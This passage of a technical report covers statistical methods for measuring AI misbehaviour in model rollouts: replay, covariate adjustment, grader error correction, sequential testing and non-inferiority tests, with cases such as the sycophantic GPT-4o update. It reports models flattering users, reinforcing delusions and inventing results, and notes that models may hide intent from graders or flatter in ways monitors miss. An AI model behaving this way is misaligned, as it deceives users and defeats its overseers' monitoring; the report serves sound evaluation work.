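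The comparison also cannot show how much the new model contributed to the difference between the openings, because the GPT-5.4 openings come from a later period. News events, the end of the school holidays, new features and new users could have changed what people wrote even without a new model. They may also have offset a prompt shift that the model caused, so the comparison could understate that shift.

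Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates was often larger within one deployment than from one to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation within deployments came from updates to the system prompt rather than from users. The researchers drew their openings from the old model's whole period of use, and concluded that drawing them from the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

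Much older prompts can still be informative. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through five recent OpenAI models. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. But for the six behaviours most closely related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. Few people used chatbots for such work in 2023, so the old conversations contain little of it.

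### Replaying the same openings through both models

A developer can replay the same openings through both models if they only need to know whether the new model is worse, not its exact rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same employees' coding sessions and a monitor labelled the results. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. OpenAI notes that this comparison avoids the shifts in usage that affect rates measured in live use.

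Replaying old prompts through both models also cancels errors that affect them equally. If an unrealistic setting halves both models' rates, the ratio of those rates will still be correct. Errors that affect the models differently remain. OpenAI found a rise in fabricated facts when it replayed ChatGPT conversations, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had created false positives, possibly more for one model than the other.

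Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose the developer takes one opening from each of *n* users and scores both models' replies to it. If the scores have variance σ² under each model and correlation ρ between the two replies to the same opening, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average difference})=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A rollout with *n* users in each arm and one score per user has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ without adjustment. Pairing removes a share ρ of that variance, whereas a covariate equally correlated with the outcome removes only ρ². At a correlation of 0.6, pairing removes 60% and the covariate 36%. Pairing removes more because the developer observes the outcomes with both models in a replay, whereas in a rollout it sees each user with one model and can only predict the outcome with the other.

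The image experiments show the benefit of comparing the same prompts on both generators. The model part is estimated this way, and its reported p-value implies a standard error of at most 0.0015. The prompt part compares different people's prompts, and its standard error was more than twice as large.

Pairing helps much less when the label is yes-or-no and the misbehaviour is rare, for the same reason that covariates help less. If both models had the risks in the earlier harassment example, the correlation between the labels on their replies would be about 0.012, and pairing would remove only about 1.2% of the variance. Pairing would help more if the developer replayed many openings per user, because lasting differences between users would also cancel. With 100 openings per user and the same uneven risks as in the earlier table, it would halve the variance.

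For rare behaviours, the main advantage of replay is that the developer can generate as many replies as it can grade without exposing anyone to the new model. It can also replay risky openings more often and reweight the results, as in the stratified sampling described earlier.

### Splitting the total effect during a rollout

Replay estimates the fixed-prompt effect, while a randomised rollout estimates the total effect. The difference estimates how much of the total comes through changes in the conversations, including what users write. Jahani and colleagues made this split for image generators. No developer appears to have published one for a chatbot rollout, so the design below is an inference from the image-generator method.

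Let *R*(new, control) be the rate of bad replies when the new model answers openings from the control arm, and define the other combinations in the same way. The total effect is then the sum of two parts:

$$R(\text{new, treatment})-R(\text{old, control})=\big[R(\text{new, control})-R(\text{old, control})\big]+\big[R(\text{new, treatment})-R(\text{new, control})\big]$$

The first bracket is the fixed-prompt effect, for the openings that users of the old model write. The second is the effect of the change in openings, with the new model answering all of them. Users are randomly assigned to the two arms, which run during the same weeks, so the seasons, news and new features that confound OpenAI's comparison affect both sets of openings alike.

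In the earlier example of people in distress, either model would fail on 29.8 of every 100,000 control-arm openings and 39.7 of every 100,000 treatment-arm openings. The fixed-prompt effect is zero, and the whole rise of 9.9 comes from the change in openings. A replay before release would have shown no increase in failures. The two parts can also have opposite signs. A new model might handle distress better than the old one but attract so many more distressed users that the developer sees no change in failures during the rollout.

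The developer could estimate the part due to openings by subtracting the replay estimate from the rollout estimate, but the result would contain the noise of both. With a million turns in each arm, and a million control-arm openings replayed through both models, its standard error would be about 3.6 per 100,000, so the true difference of 9.9 would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the developer instead had the new model answer a million openings from each arm and compared the two rates directly, the standard error would fall to 2.6. These figures assume that turns are independent, as in the earlier example.

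The direct comparison is also less vulnerable to faults in the replay environment. The subtraction takes the total effect from live replies and the fixed-prompt effect from replayed ones, so a replay fault can look like a change in users' behaviour. If replay made the new model 10% less likely to fail than in the live product, the estimated effect of changes in users' behaviour would be too high by 3 failures per 100,000. When all the replies come from replay, the same fault makes the estimated difference 10% too small but can't create a difference where none exists.

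Pairing cannot reduce the noise in this comparison because the openings in the two arms come from different people. Users were randomly assigned to the arms, so covariate adjustment still can. The outcome is now the new model's graded replies to each user's openings, and the user's record from before the split is still a valid covariate. The old model's past replies to a user may predict this outcome less well than they predict the live outcome in the control arm.

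The split leaves out any change in how much people use the product. If the new model fails as often per turn as the old one but people send 10% more messages, they get 10% more bad replies, yet both parts of the split are zero. The developer also needs to compare turns per user.

### Tools and earlier replies

Replay is hardest when the model uses tools. A coding agent may edit files, run programs and contact other services, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In tests on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair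 in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A realistic simulation can still give the wrong rate for a rare behaviour, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The simulator works best when the replayed model makes much the same tool calls as the original, because it can then reuse the recorded responses. If all the sessions come from the old model, the simulation will tend to be more realistic for the old model than for the new one, and running both models through it will not cancel that error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparison reduced this problem by using sessions from both GPT-5.4 and an early version of GPT-5.5.

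Earlier replies in the same conversation complicate the split. An opening from the middle of a conversation includes the assigned model's previous replies. Suppose the new model invents a test result in its second reply and defends it in its fifth. When the new model answers a control-arm opening at the fifth turn, the earlier replies come from the old model, so there is no invented result to defend. The split would count the later false claim as an effect of the openings, although the user may have written the same messages in both cases. The part due to openings therefore includes both changes in what users write and the effects of the model's own earlier replies.

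A developer could avoid this by analysing only the first message of each conversation, if the product carries no memories over from earlier conversations. Any difference between the arms' first messages must then come from users. But this leaves out whatever happens within a conversation, which may be most of the effect for emotional reliance.

Simulating several turns, with another model playing the user, could fill that gap. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that extra turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so extra turns might still matter for detecting a change of 10% or 20%. OpenAI runs longer simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but it makes the simulated users adversarial to find weaknesses, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary users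 would encounter a problem.

Each user's first prompt after assignment provides a check on the procedure. Users write it before they have seen the new model, so if the developer replays both arms' first prompts through the same model, the rates of bad replies should differ only by chance. A difference too large to be chance would point to a fault in the random assignment, the logging or the replay, which the developer should find before attributing any later difference to a change in what people write.

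## How the outcome is counted and graded

A rollout with sound randomisation and valid covariates can still give misleading results if the developer counts failures in the wrong unit or the grader mislabels replies. Covariate adjustment cannot correct either error, because it only removes chance differences between the users in the two arms.

### Failures per turn, per conversation and per user

Suppose each arm has 100,000 users. During the week, 95,000 of them make ordinary requests and 5,000 write about being in distress. As in the earlier distress example, both models fail on 0.01% of ordinary turns and 1% of distress turns. The new model asks more follow-up questions, so people with ordinary requests send 20 messages instead of 10, and people in distress send 12 instead of 10. Everyone has two conversations under either model.

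| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turns | 950,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Distress turns | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Failures | 595 | 790 |
| Failures per 100,000 turns | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 298 | 395 |
| Users with at least one failure, per 100,000 | 573 | 758 |

The last row assumes failures on different turns are independent. The new model looks a third safer per turn but a third more harmful per user, even though both models are equally likely to fail on a given kind of message. The per-turn rate falls because the extra ordinary turns dilute the risky ones, while the other two measures rise because each user has more turns in which something can go wrong.

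Failures per conversation can mislead too. If a new model led people to spread the same messages over twice as many conversations, the rate would halve even if the replies stayed the same.

The number of users assigned to each arm is the only one of these denominators that the new model cannot change. It has to include people who stopped sending messages, since the model may affect who stays active. Failures per assigned user is therefore the best measure of how much harm a rollout does, while the per-turn rate is more useful to an engineer repairing the model. A developer should report both, along with the number of turns per user. The share of users with at least one failure also helps because a single automated account can't dominate it, but it counts someone who got fifty replies encouraging a delusion the same as someone who got one.

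Williams and colleagues published rates per turn, and each grader labelled only the last reply in the conversation it read. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or manic beliefs in about 5 of every 100,000 turns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, cites an OpenAI figure that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because the first is a rate of bad replies and the second is the share of users who may be unwell. But a rate that looks negligible per turn may still involve many people.

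### Standard errors when users are randomised and turns are graded

*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) distinguishes count metrics from ratio metrics. Failures per user is a count metric because the developer both randomises and averages over users, so the ordinary standard error applies. Failures per turn is a ratio metric because it divides total failures by total turns, and both totals depend on which users were assigned to the arm.

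Treating each turn as a separate observation makes the standard error too small. If every user has *m* turns and $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns by the same user, the true variance is larger by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho_w$$

In the earlier harassment example with 100 turns per user, $\rho_w$ was only about 0.01, but that was enough to double the variance.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, simulated 1,000 users, some with about two observations each and others with about 30. Treating the observations as independent gave an average standard error of 0.0052, but the estimate's actual standard deviation was 0.0090. If the standard errors in both arms of a rollout were understated by the same proportion, a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 25% of the time.

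The delta method gives the right answer from two numbers per user. Let $S_i$ be user *i*'s failures, $N_i$ the same user's turns, and *K* the number of users in the arm. The estimated rate is $\hat r=\bar S/\bar N$, and its error is

$$\hat r-r=\frac{\bar S-r\bar N}{\bar N}$$

In a large sample the denominator barely varies, so we can treat it as a constant, $\mu_N$. The numerator is then an ordinary average over independent users, which gives

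$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{var}(S_i-rN_i)}{K\mu_N^2}$$

The quantity $S_i-rN_i$ is how many more failures a user had than we would expect from their number of turns. The developer calculates its variance in each arm and adds the two. A regression on individual turns gives nearly the same result if the analyst clusters the standard errors by user, which accounts for correlation between turns from the same person.

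In the same simulation, a mixed-effects model, a common alternative for grouped data, also gave a reasonable standard error. But it estimated an average of 0.547 when the true average over observations was 0.667, because it weighted every user about equally and heavy users had higher rates. A developer that grades at most ten turns per person also gives heavy users less weight, without meaning to. To recover the per-turn rate, it has to reweight the graded turns, as with the oversampled risky turns earlier.

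For ratios, Zhang and colleagues recommend the versions of CUPED that work directly with averages, because these combine easily with the delta method. In each arm, the developer adjusts both average failures and average turns for users' past failures and past turns, then divides the adjusted failures by the adjusted turns. If one arm happens to contain more heavy users, it will have more failures and more turns, and the two excesses largely cancel in the ratio. Adjusting only the failures can make the estimate worse because it removes one excess and leaves the other.

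*Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) describes how to turn the ratio into one number per user, $S_i-cN_i$, where *c* can be the control arm's rate. In the example above, the new model's 1.96 million turns would have produced 1,166 failures at the old model's rate, but they produced 790. Dividing the shortfall of 376 by those turns gives the difference between the two rates, 19.2 per 100,000. Ordinary CUPED can then run on the per-user numbers. The number of turns a user sends during the rollout is not a valid covariate, but it can be in the denominator because there it is part of the outcome.

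### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies. If the true failure rate is *r*, the rate the developer measures is

$$sr+f(1-r)$$

If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured difference between the arms is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$. For rare behaviours, false positives can outnumber the real cases even when *f* is tiny. The table assumes a true harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 turns under the old model, and a grader that catches 80% of harassment and flags 0.1% of harmless replies from that model.

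| Grader's errors on the new model | True rate, old → new | Measured rate, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the old model | 56.0 → 63.4 | 144.7 → 150.7 |
| Flags 0.12% of harmless replies | 56.0 → 56.0 | 144.7 → 164.7 |
| Catches only 60% of harassment | 56.0 → 70.0 | 144.7 → 141.9 |

In the first row, the grader correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless replies, yet more than two-thirds of its flags are false. A true rise of 13% appears as a 4% rise, and the number of turns per arm needed to detect it increases from 1.7 million to 6.6 million.

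In the second row, the models are equally safe, but the new one is blunter and the grader sometimes misclassifies blunt replies as abusive, creating a false rise of 20 per 100,000. With two million turns in each arm, that is about five standard errors from zero if turns are independent. No covariate can remove the false rise, because it comes from grading errors rather than differences between the users in the two arms. Adjustment would shrink the standard error and make the false effect look more certain.

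The third row is more dangerous because harassment rises by a quarter while the measured rate falls slightly. The new model is abusive in a politer style that the grader often misses.

OpenAI's graders use the model's written reasoning to detect misaligned actions such as lying about tools. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The grader would then catch fewer of the new model's failures, and the new model would look safer than it is. In their tests on public conversations, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for these behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

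Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He had AI judges mark answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). For this judge, $s-f$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it did little better than guessing on Gemma's. A second judge made much the same mistake. The same arithmetic applies to spotting harassment, although that is a different task from marking exam answers.

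*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of misbehaviour and found that the more capable ones agreed more closely with human experts about severity and detected real problems more accurately. A developer that upgrades its grader during a rollout has to regrade the earlier replies, or the change of grader will look like a change in the model's behaviour.

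### Correcting the grader with human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of machine predictions, without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. *More power to you* (Mozer and Miratrix, 2023) develops a similar method for randomised trials in which people can read only some of the texts.

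In a rollout, the grader labels a large sample of replies from each arm, and people label a random subsample of the same replies. Let $\bar G_a$ be the rate the grader reports for all graded replies in arm *a*. Let $\bar G_a^{\ell}$ and $\bar H_a^{\ell}$ be the rates that the grader and the people report for the subsample. The corrected rate is

$$\tilde r_a=\bar G_a-\left(\bar G_a^{\ell}-\bar H_a^{\ell}\right)$$

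The bracket estimates the grader's error on that arm's replies. Suppose 10% of each model's replies are flattering. The grader correctly flags 80% of these, and wrongly flags 5% of the old model's other replies and 7% of the new model's. The table shows what the developer would find on average.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's rate, one million replies | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Grader's rate minus human rate, 5,000 replies | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
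| Corrected rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The correction removes the false rise of 1.8 points. If the 5,000 replies in each arm come from different users, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 0.54 points, compared with 0.60 from the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the grader a weight, λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\tilde r_a=\bar H_a^{\ell}-\lambda\left(\bar G_a^{\ell}-\bar G_a\right)$$

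With λ = 1 this is the previous formula. The best λ cuts the standard error to about 0.45 points, as if people had labelled 1.7 times as many replies. In Mozer and Miratrix's version, if people label a share *h* of the texts and the machine scores explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in human scores, the variance of the estimate is $1-R^2(1-h)$ times what the human labels alone would give. If $R^2$ is 0.5 and people label a quarter of the texts, the variance of the estimate falls by 37.5%.

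The second formula is CUPED again, with the grader's label as the covariate and λ as the slope. Using the grader's scores does not break the validity rule, even though the assigned model wrote the replies being scored, because the comparison stays within one arm. People label a random sample of that arm's replies, so the expected gap between $\bar G_a^{\ell}$ and $\bar G_a$ is zero, however the model has changed the replies. The scores help to estimate each arm's own average. If the developer instead used them to adjust for differences between the arms, as with an ordinary covariate, it would subtract much of the effect it wants to measure. Mozer and Miratrix want their machine scores to reflect the treatment's effect on the text, and in their simulations they trained a separate scoring model for each arm.

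The developer needs human labels from both arms. In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models' scores with error rates from one shared set of labels widened the false gap to 33 points. The PPI++ correction, which used separate labels for each model, restored the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true lead of 4.8. A developer should distrust even the corrected comparison when the grader is nearly useless on one model's replies.

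*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictions must not depend on the data under analysis. A developer that tunes its grader's prompt to match human labels therefore needs a fresh set of labels for the correction.

Random labelling is very inefficient when the behaviour is rare. In the harassment example, 10,000 labelled replies per arm would contain only five or six real cases. For the second row of the table, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 49 per 100,000 for the basic correction. This is worse than the 33 from human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. The best λ lowers the standard error to 29, which is still larger than the false effect of 20.

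Having people check only the flagged replies takes much less work. With two million graded turns in each arm, the grader would flag about 2,900 replies from the old model and 3,300 from the new one. People who read all 6,200 would confirm about 900 in each arm, which would remove the false rise. The standard error of the difference between the arms would be about 2 per 100,000.

Checking flagged replies does not reveal the cases that the grader missed. In the third row of the table, the confirmed rates would be 44.8 and 42.0, so the new model would still look safer. To find missed cases, the developer has to label replies that the grader passed, and only about 11 in 100,000 of those are harassment under the old model. The developer can sample more heavily from the replies that the grader came closest to flagging, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

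Human labels can also be wrong. Mozer and Miratrix point out that their correction reproduces whatever biases the human scorers have. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with its factual-error grader on 75% of claims, and that a review of the disagreements suggested the grader found more of the real errors than the people did. The people labelling replies should at least not know which model wrote them.

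In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments at Amazon to rank three versions of a search system that he could not separate using the AI judgments alone. A live test confirmed the ranking. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since a random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six, and Divekar notes that nobody has tested his version of the method on dialogue.

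### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that a live test can favour a flattering model if it measures the wrong outcome. The company narrowed down many candidate versions by their scores on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version known internally as HH stood out when OpenAI tried the finalists on some of its users. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

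Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member told the reporters that HH had felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although research on related behaviour was under way. Managers chose to rely on the positive test results over a few people's impressions.

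OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once that the model's praise was absurd. By Sunday the company had decided the model was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

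Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Covariate adjustment would not have helped. It could have made the mistake easier to defend, because a more precise result would have given managers a stronger reason to overrule the testers. Returning to a product each day is a stable habit, like searching on Bing. If its correlation with past use were 0.7, CUPED would typically have raised the z-score for the improvement in return rates by about 40%. OpenAI has not published the size of the improvement or said whether it adjusted the figures.

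People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and return rates can't be used to tell these reasons apart. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, and no doubt many do, so return rates have some value as a measure. Thumbs-up ratings had the further weakness that OpenAI had added them to the signals it trained the update on, then counted them again in the live test. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that test because of the flattery.

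Grading the replies in both arms for flattery would have measured the fault directly, including in conversations where the user noticed nothing wrong. Sheahan later had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and the judges found some failures that users seemed not to have noticed.

### How OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5

By August 2025, OpenAI had measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5's main, faster model by grading a random sample of replies and comparing them with those of the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell by a similar proportion, from 0.145 to 0.052.

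This measure is per turn because the sample consisted of replies. The split between free and paying users is sound if OpenAI classified people by the plan they had before assignment, because a new model could lead some people to subscribe. OpenAI called the results preliminary and published them without the underlying rates, the sample size, a confidence interval or the grader's error rates. It did not mention covariate adjustment.

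The grader's errors matter more than usual here because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to reduce a sycophancy score assigned to its replies. If a similar grader produced the live figures, GPT-5 may partly have learned to flatter in ways that the grader does not detect, as in the third row of the harassment table. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because even with no false alarms, the grader would have to miss more than two-thirds of the sycophantic replies from GPT-5 that it would have caught from GPT-4o. Human labels on a few thousand replies from each arm could have settled the question.

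A 69% fall in sycophantic replies is large enough to detect without covariate adjustment. If 5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, detecting that fall would take about 410 independent replies per arm.

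## Checking results repeatedly and deciding when to roll back

The tests and intervals described so far assume that the developer analyses the data once, on a date chosen in advance. In a real rollout, new grades arrive every day, and a team whose model may be harming people has good reason to check them daily. If the team runs an ordinary 5% test at each check and rolls back the first time the result is significant, it will roll back many harmless models.

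### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Suppose the two models are identical. One test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With two equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3%. This is less than the 9.8% for two separate experiments, because the second look includes the data from the first. The chance keeps growing, to about 22% after 14 daily looks and 27% after 28, if each day adds the same amount of independent data.

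*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated trials with no real effect, checked each one 100 times, and got a false alarm in 37.6% of them. As *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out, a team that keeps testing for long enough will eventually get a significant result from two identical products. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common way of monitoring an AI grader, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. This method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

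### Planned looks with higher thresholds

A group sequential test fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a higher threshold at each look than a single test would need, so that the overall chance of a false alarm is 5%. The table gives the z-scores needed for significance at four equally spaced looks under the two best-known schemes.

| Look | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
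| 1 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| Chance of any false alarm | 12.6% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien–Fleming needs only about 2% more users than a single test for the same 80% power, but it stops the test early only for a very large effect. Pocock needs about 20% more users but detects serious early harm sooner, which may justify the extra users in a safety test.

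If the dates may change, the developer can use a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% can be used by the time a given fraction of the planned information has arrived. Information doesn't accumulate evenly over time, because a day with half the users on the new model adds far more than a day with 1%.

The standard thresholds assume that each look adds data independent of the earlier data. *Let Them Peek* (2026) notes that daily metrics on large platforms break this assumption because each day's results are correlated with the last. In a chatbot rollout, the same people come back, so an arm that had more risky users on Monday will still have them on Tuesday. One remedy is to score each user once over the first seven days after assignment and add users to the analysis as their week ends. Adjusting for users' past records also helps because it removes some of the lasting differences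 between users that cause the correlation.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the experiment, that all contain the true effect at once with 95% probability. The developer can look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, derived one that works with regression adjustment. After *n* users, the interval is the adjusted estimate plus or minus

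$$\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+\lambda}{n}\,\log\!\left(\frac{n+\lambda}{\lambda\alpha^2}\right)}$$

Here *q* is the share of users with the new model, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation left after adjustment, and α is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The first factor is the ordinary standard error, and the second replaces the usual 1.96. The developer sets the constant λ in advance, and it determines when the sequence is tightest. Lindon and colleagues recommend $\lambda=\sigma^2/(d^2q(1-q))$, where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ is an estimate of $\hat\sigma$ from before the experiment.

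| *n*/λ | Number replacing 1.96 | Width compared with an ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 times |

The recommended λ is sensible because an ordinary test has 80% power to detect *d* when *n* is 7.8 times λ, which is close to where the sequence is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval, at about 8.2 times λ. Even at that size, the sequence is 55% wider than the ordinary interval, and matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many users.

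Covariates affect the calculation only through the estimate and $\hat\sigma$. In the flattery example, with 50,000 users per arm and *d* set at 0.30 points, the margins of error are as follows.

| | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | ±0.25 | ±0.39 |
| CUPED | ±0.20 | ±0.31 |

The adjusted estimate of 0.18 now has an interval from −0.13 to 0.49. Allowing checks at any time widens the interval, and CUPED removes a little over half of that extra width.

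A sequential test can stop early despite its wide intervals if the effect is large. In one simulation by Lindon and colleagues, a single test designed for 95% power needed 2,676 observations, while the sequential test stopped after 1,806 on average. When the true effect was twice as large as planned for, the sequential test stopped after 515.

The method was also applied to video start delay in a software release at Netflix. Devices' earlier and later delays had a correlation of about 0.7. In simulations based on those data, the test needed about 4,120 observations on average with adjustment and 9,350 without. The reduction would be much smaller for a rare harm.

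If the developer knows in advance when it will check the results, group sequential tests are usually better than always-valid methods. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, cites a comparison at Spotify, where he works, in which group sequential tests had a power of about 0.90 and always-valid methods 0.72 to 0.76. Spotify analyses its data in batches, which suits group sequential tests.

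Other researchers have extended these methods to adaptive experiments, which change the assignment probabilities as results come in. A rollout that expands when early results look good is a mild example. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) develops precise estimates that remain valid whenever the experimenter stops. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) uses covariate adjustment to narrow the valid but often wide confidence sequences of a design by Liang and Bojinov. Arbour and colleagues note that the covariates in such designs can include AI predictions.

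### Exact guarantees and rare events

Lindon and colleagues give two kinds of guarantee. The first is exact at every sample size, but only if outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed errors of equal variance. A label that is "no" 99.95% of the time is far from meeting those assumptions. The second, which the formula above uses, needs only random assignment and mild conditions, but it is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the sample grows. In a simulation with no true effect and a badly wrong linear model, the asymptotic version gave 38 false alarms in 1,000 runs, compared with 722 for an ordinary test repeated after every observation. However, that simulation used continuous outcomes rather than rare yes-or-no labels.

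The asymptotic version can mislead early in a rollout when events are rare. Suppose both models give a bad reply on 50 of every 100,000 turns, 1% of turns come from the new model, and the developer has set λ to detect a rise of 10 per 100,000. After 300,000 turns, the new model has written 3,000 replies, and there is about a 22% chance that none of them is bad. If none is, the estimated variance in the treatment arm is zero, so the standard error reflects only the control arm. The interval for the change then runs from about −93 to −7 per 100,000, and the developer would conclude that the new model is safer, although both models have the same rate of bad replies. An exact calculation shows that zero bad replies in 3,000 turns is compatible with any rate up to about 100 per 100,000.

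An exact alternative is to treat the test as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and picks a ratio *R* by which it fears the new model may have raised the risk. Whenever a user gets their first bad reply, it multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{R}{1+q(R-1)}\ \text{ if the user has the new model,}\qquad \frac{1}{1+q(R-1)}\ \text{ if not}$$

If the new model makes no difference to anybody, each of these users had it with probability *q*, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), someone making fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20, so the developer raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. With an even split and *R* = 2, each failure under the new model multiplies the wealth by 4/3 and each failure under the old model multiplies it by 2/3. The alarm would sound if the first 11 failures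 all came from the new model.

This guarantee holds from the first failure onwards, as long as the developer assigned each user independently with the same probability. The test ignores covariates, but they would add little for events this rare.

### Why "no significant increase" does not show safety

A test may find no harm either because the model is safe or because the test is too small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update lowers quality by 0.20, four times the tolerated loss of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless there is clear evidence of excessive harm would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that quality is acceptable would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

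The stricter rule is a non-inferiority test. The developer first chooses a tolerated increase Δ, also called the non-inferiority margin, and accepts the new model only if the data rule out an increase that large:

$$\hat\tau+1.645\times\mathrm{SE}<\Delta$$

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. The rows below are for a behaviour that occurs on 50 of every 100,000 turns. The tolerated rise is 10 per 100,000, and the observed rise in each row is 3 per 100,000.

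| Turns per arm | Failures, old → new | Upper bound on the rise | Significant increase? | Rise of 10 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 → 106 | 14.8 | No | No |
| 1 million | 500 → 530 | 8.3 | No | Yes |
| 10 million | 5,000 → 5,300 | 4.7 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows both show no significant increase, but only the second supports a release. A dangerous model is more likely to pass the test for significant harm when there is less data. A model whose true rise exceeds the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, however little data there is. A safe model needs plenty of data to pass the non-inferiority test, so only this test gives a team in a hurry a reason to collect more data.

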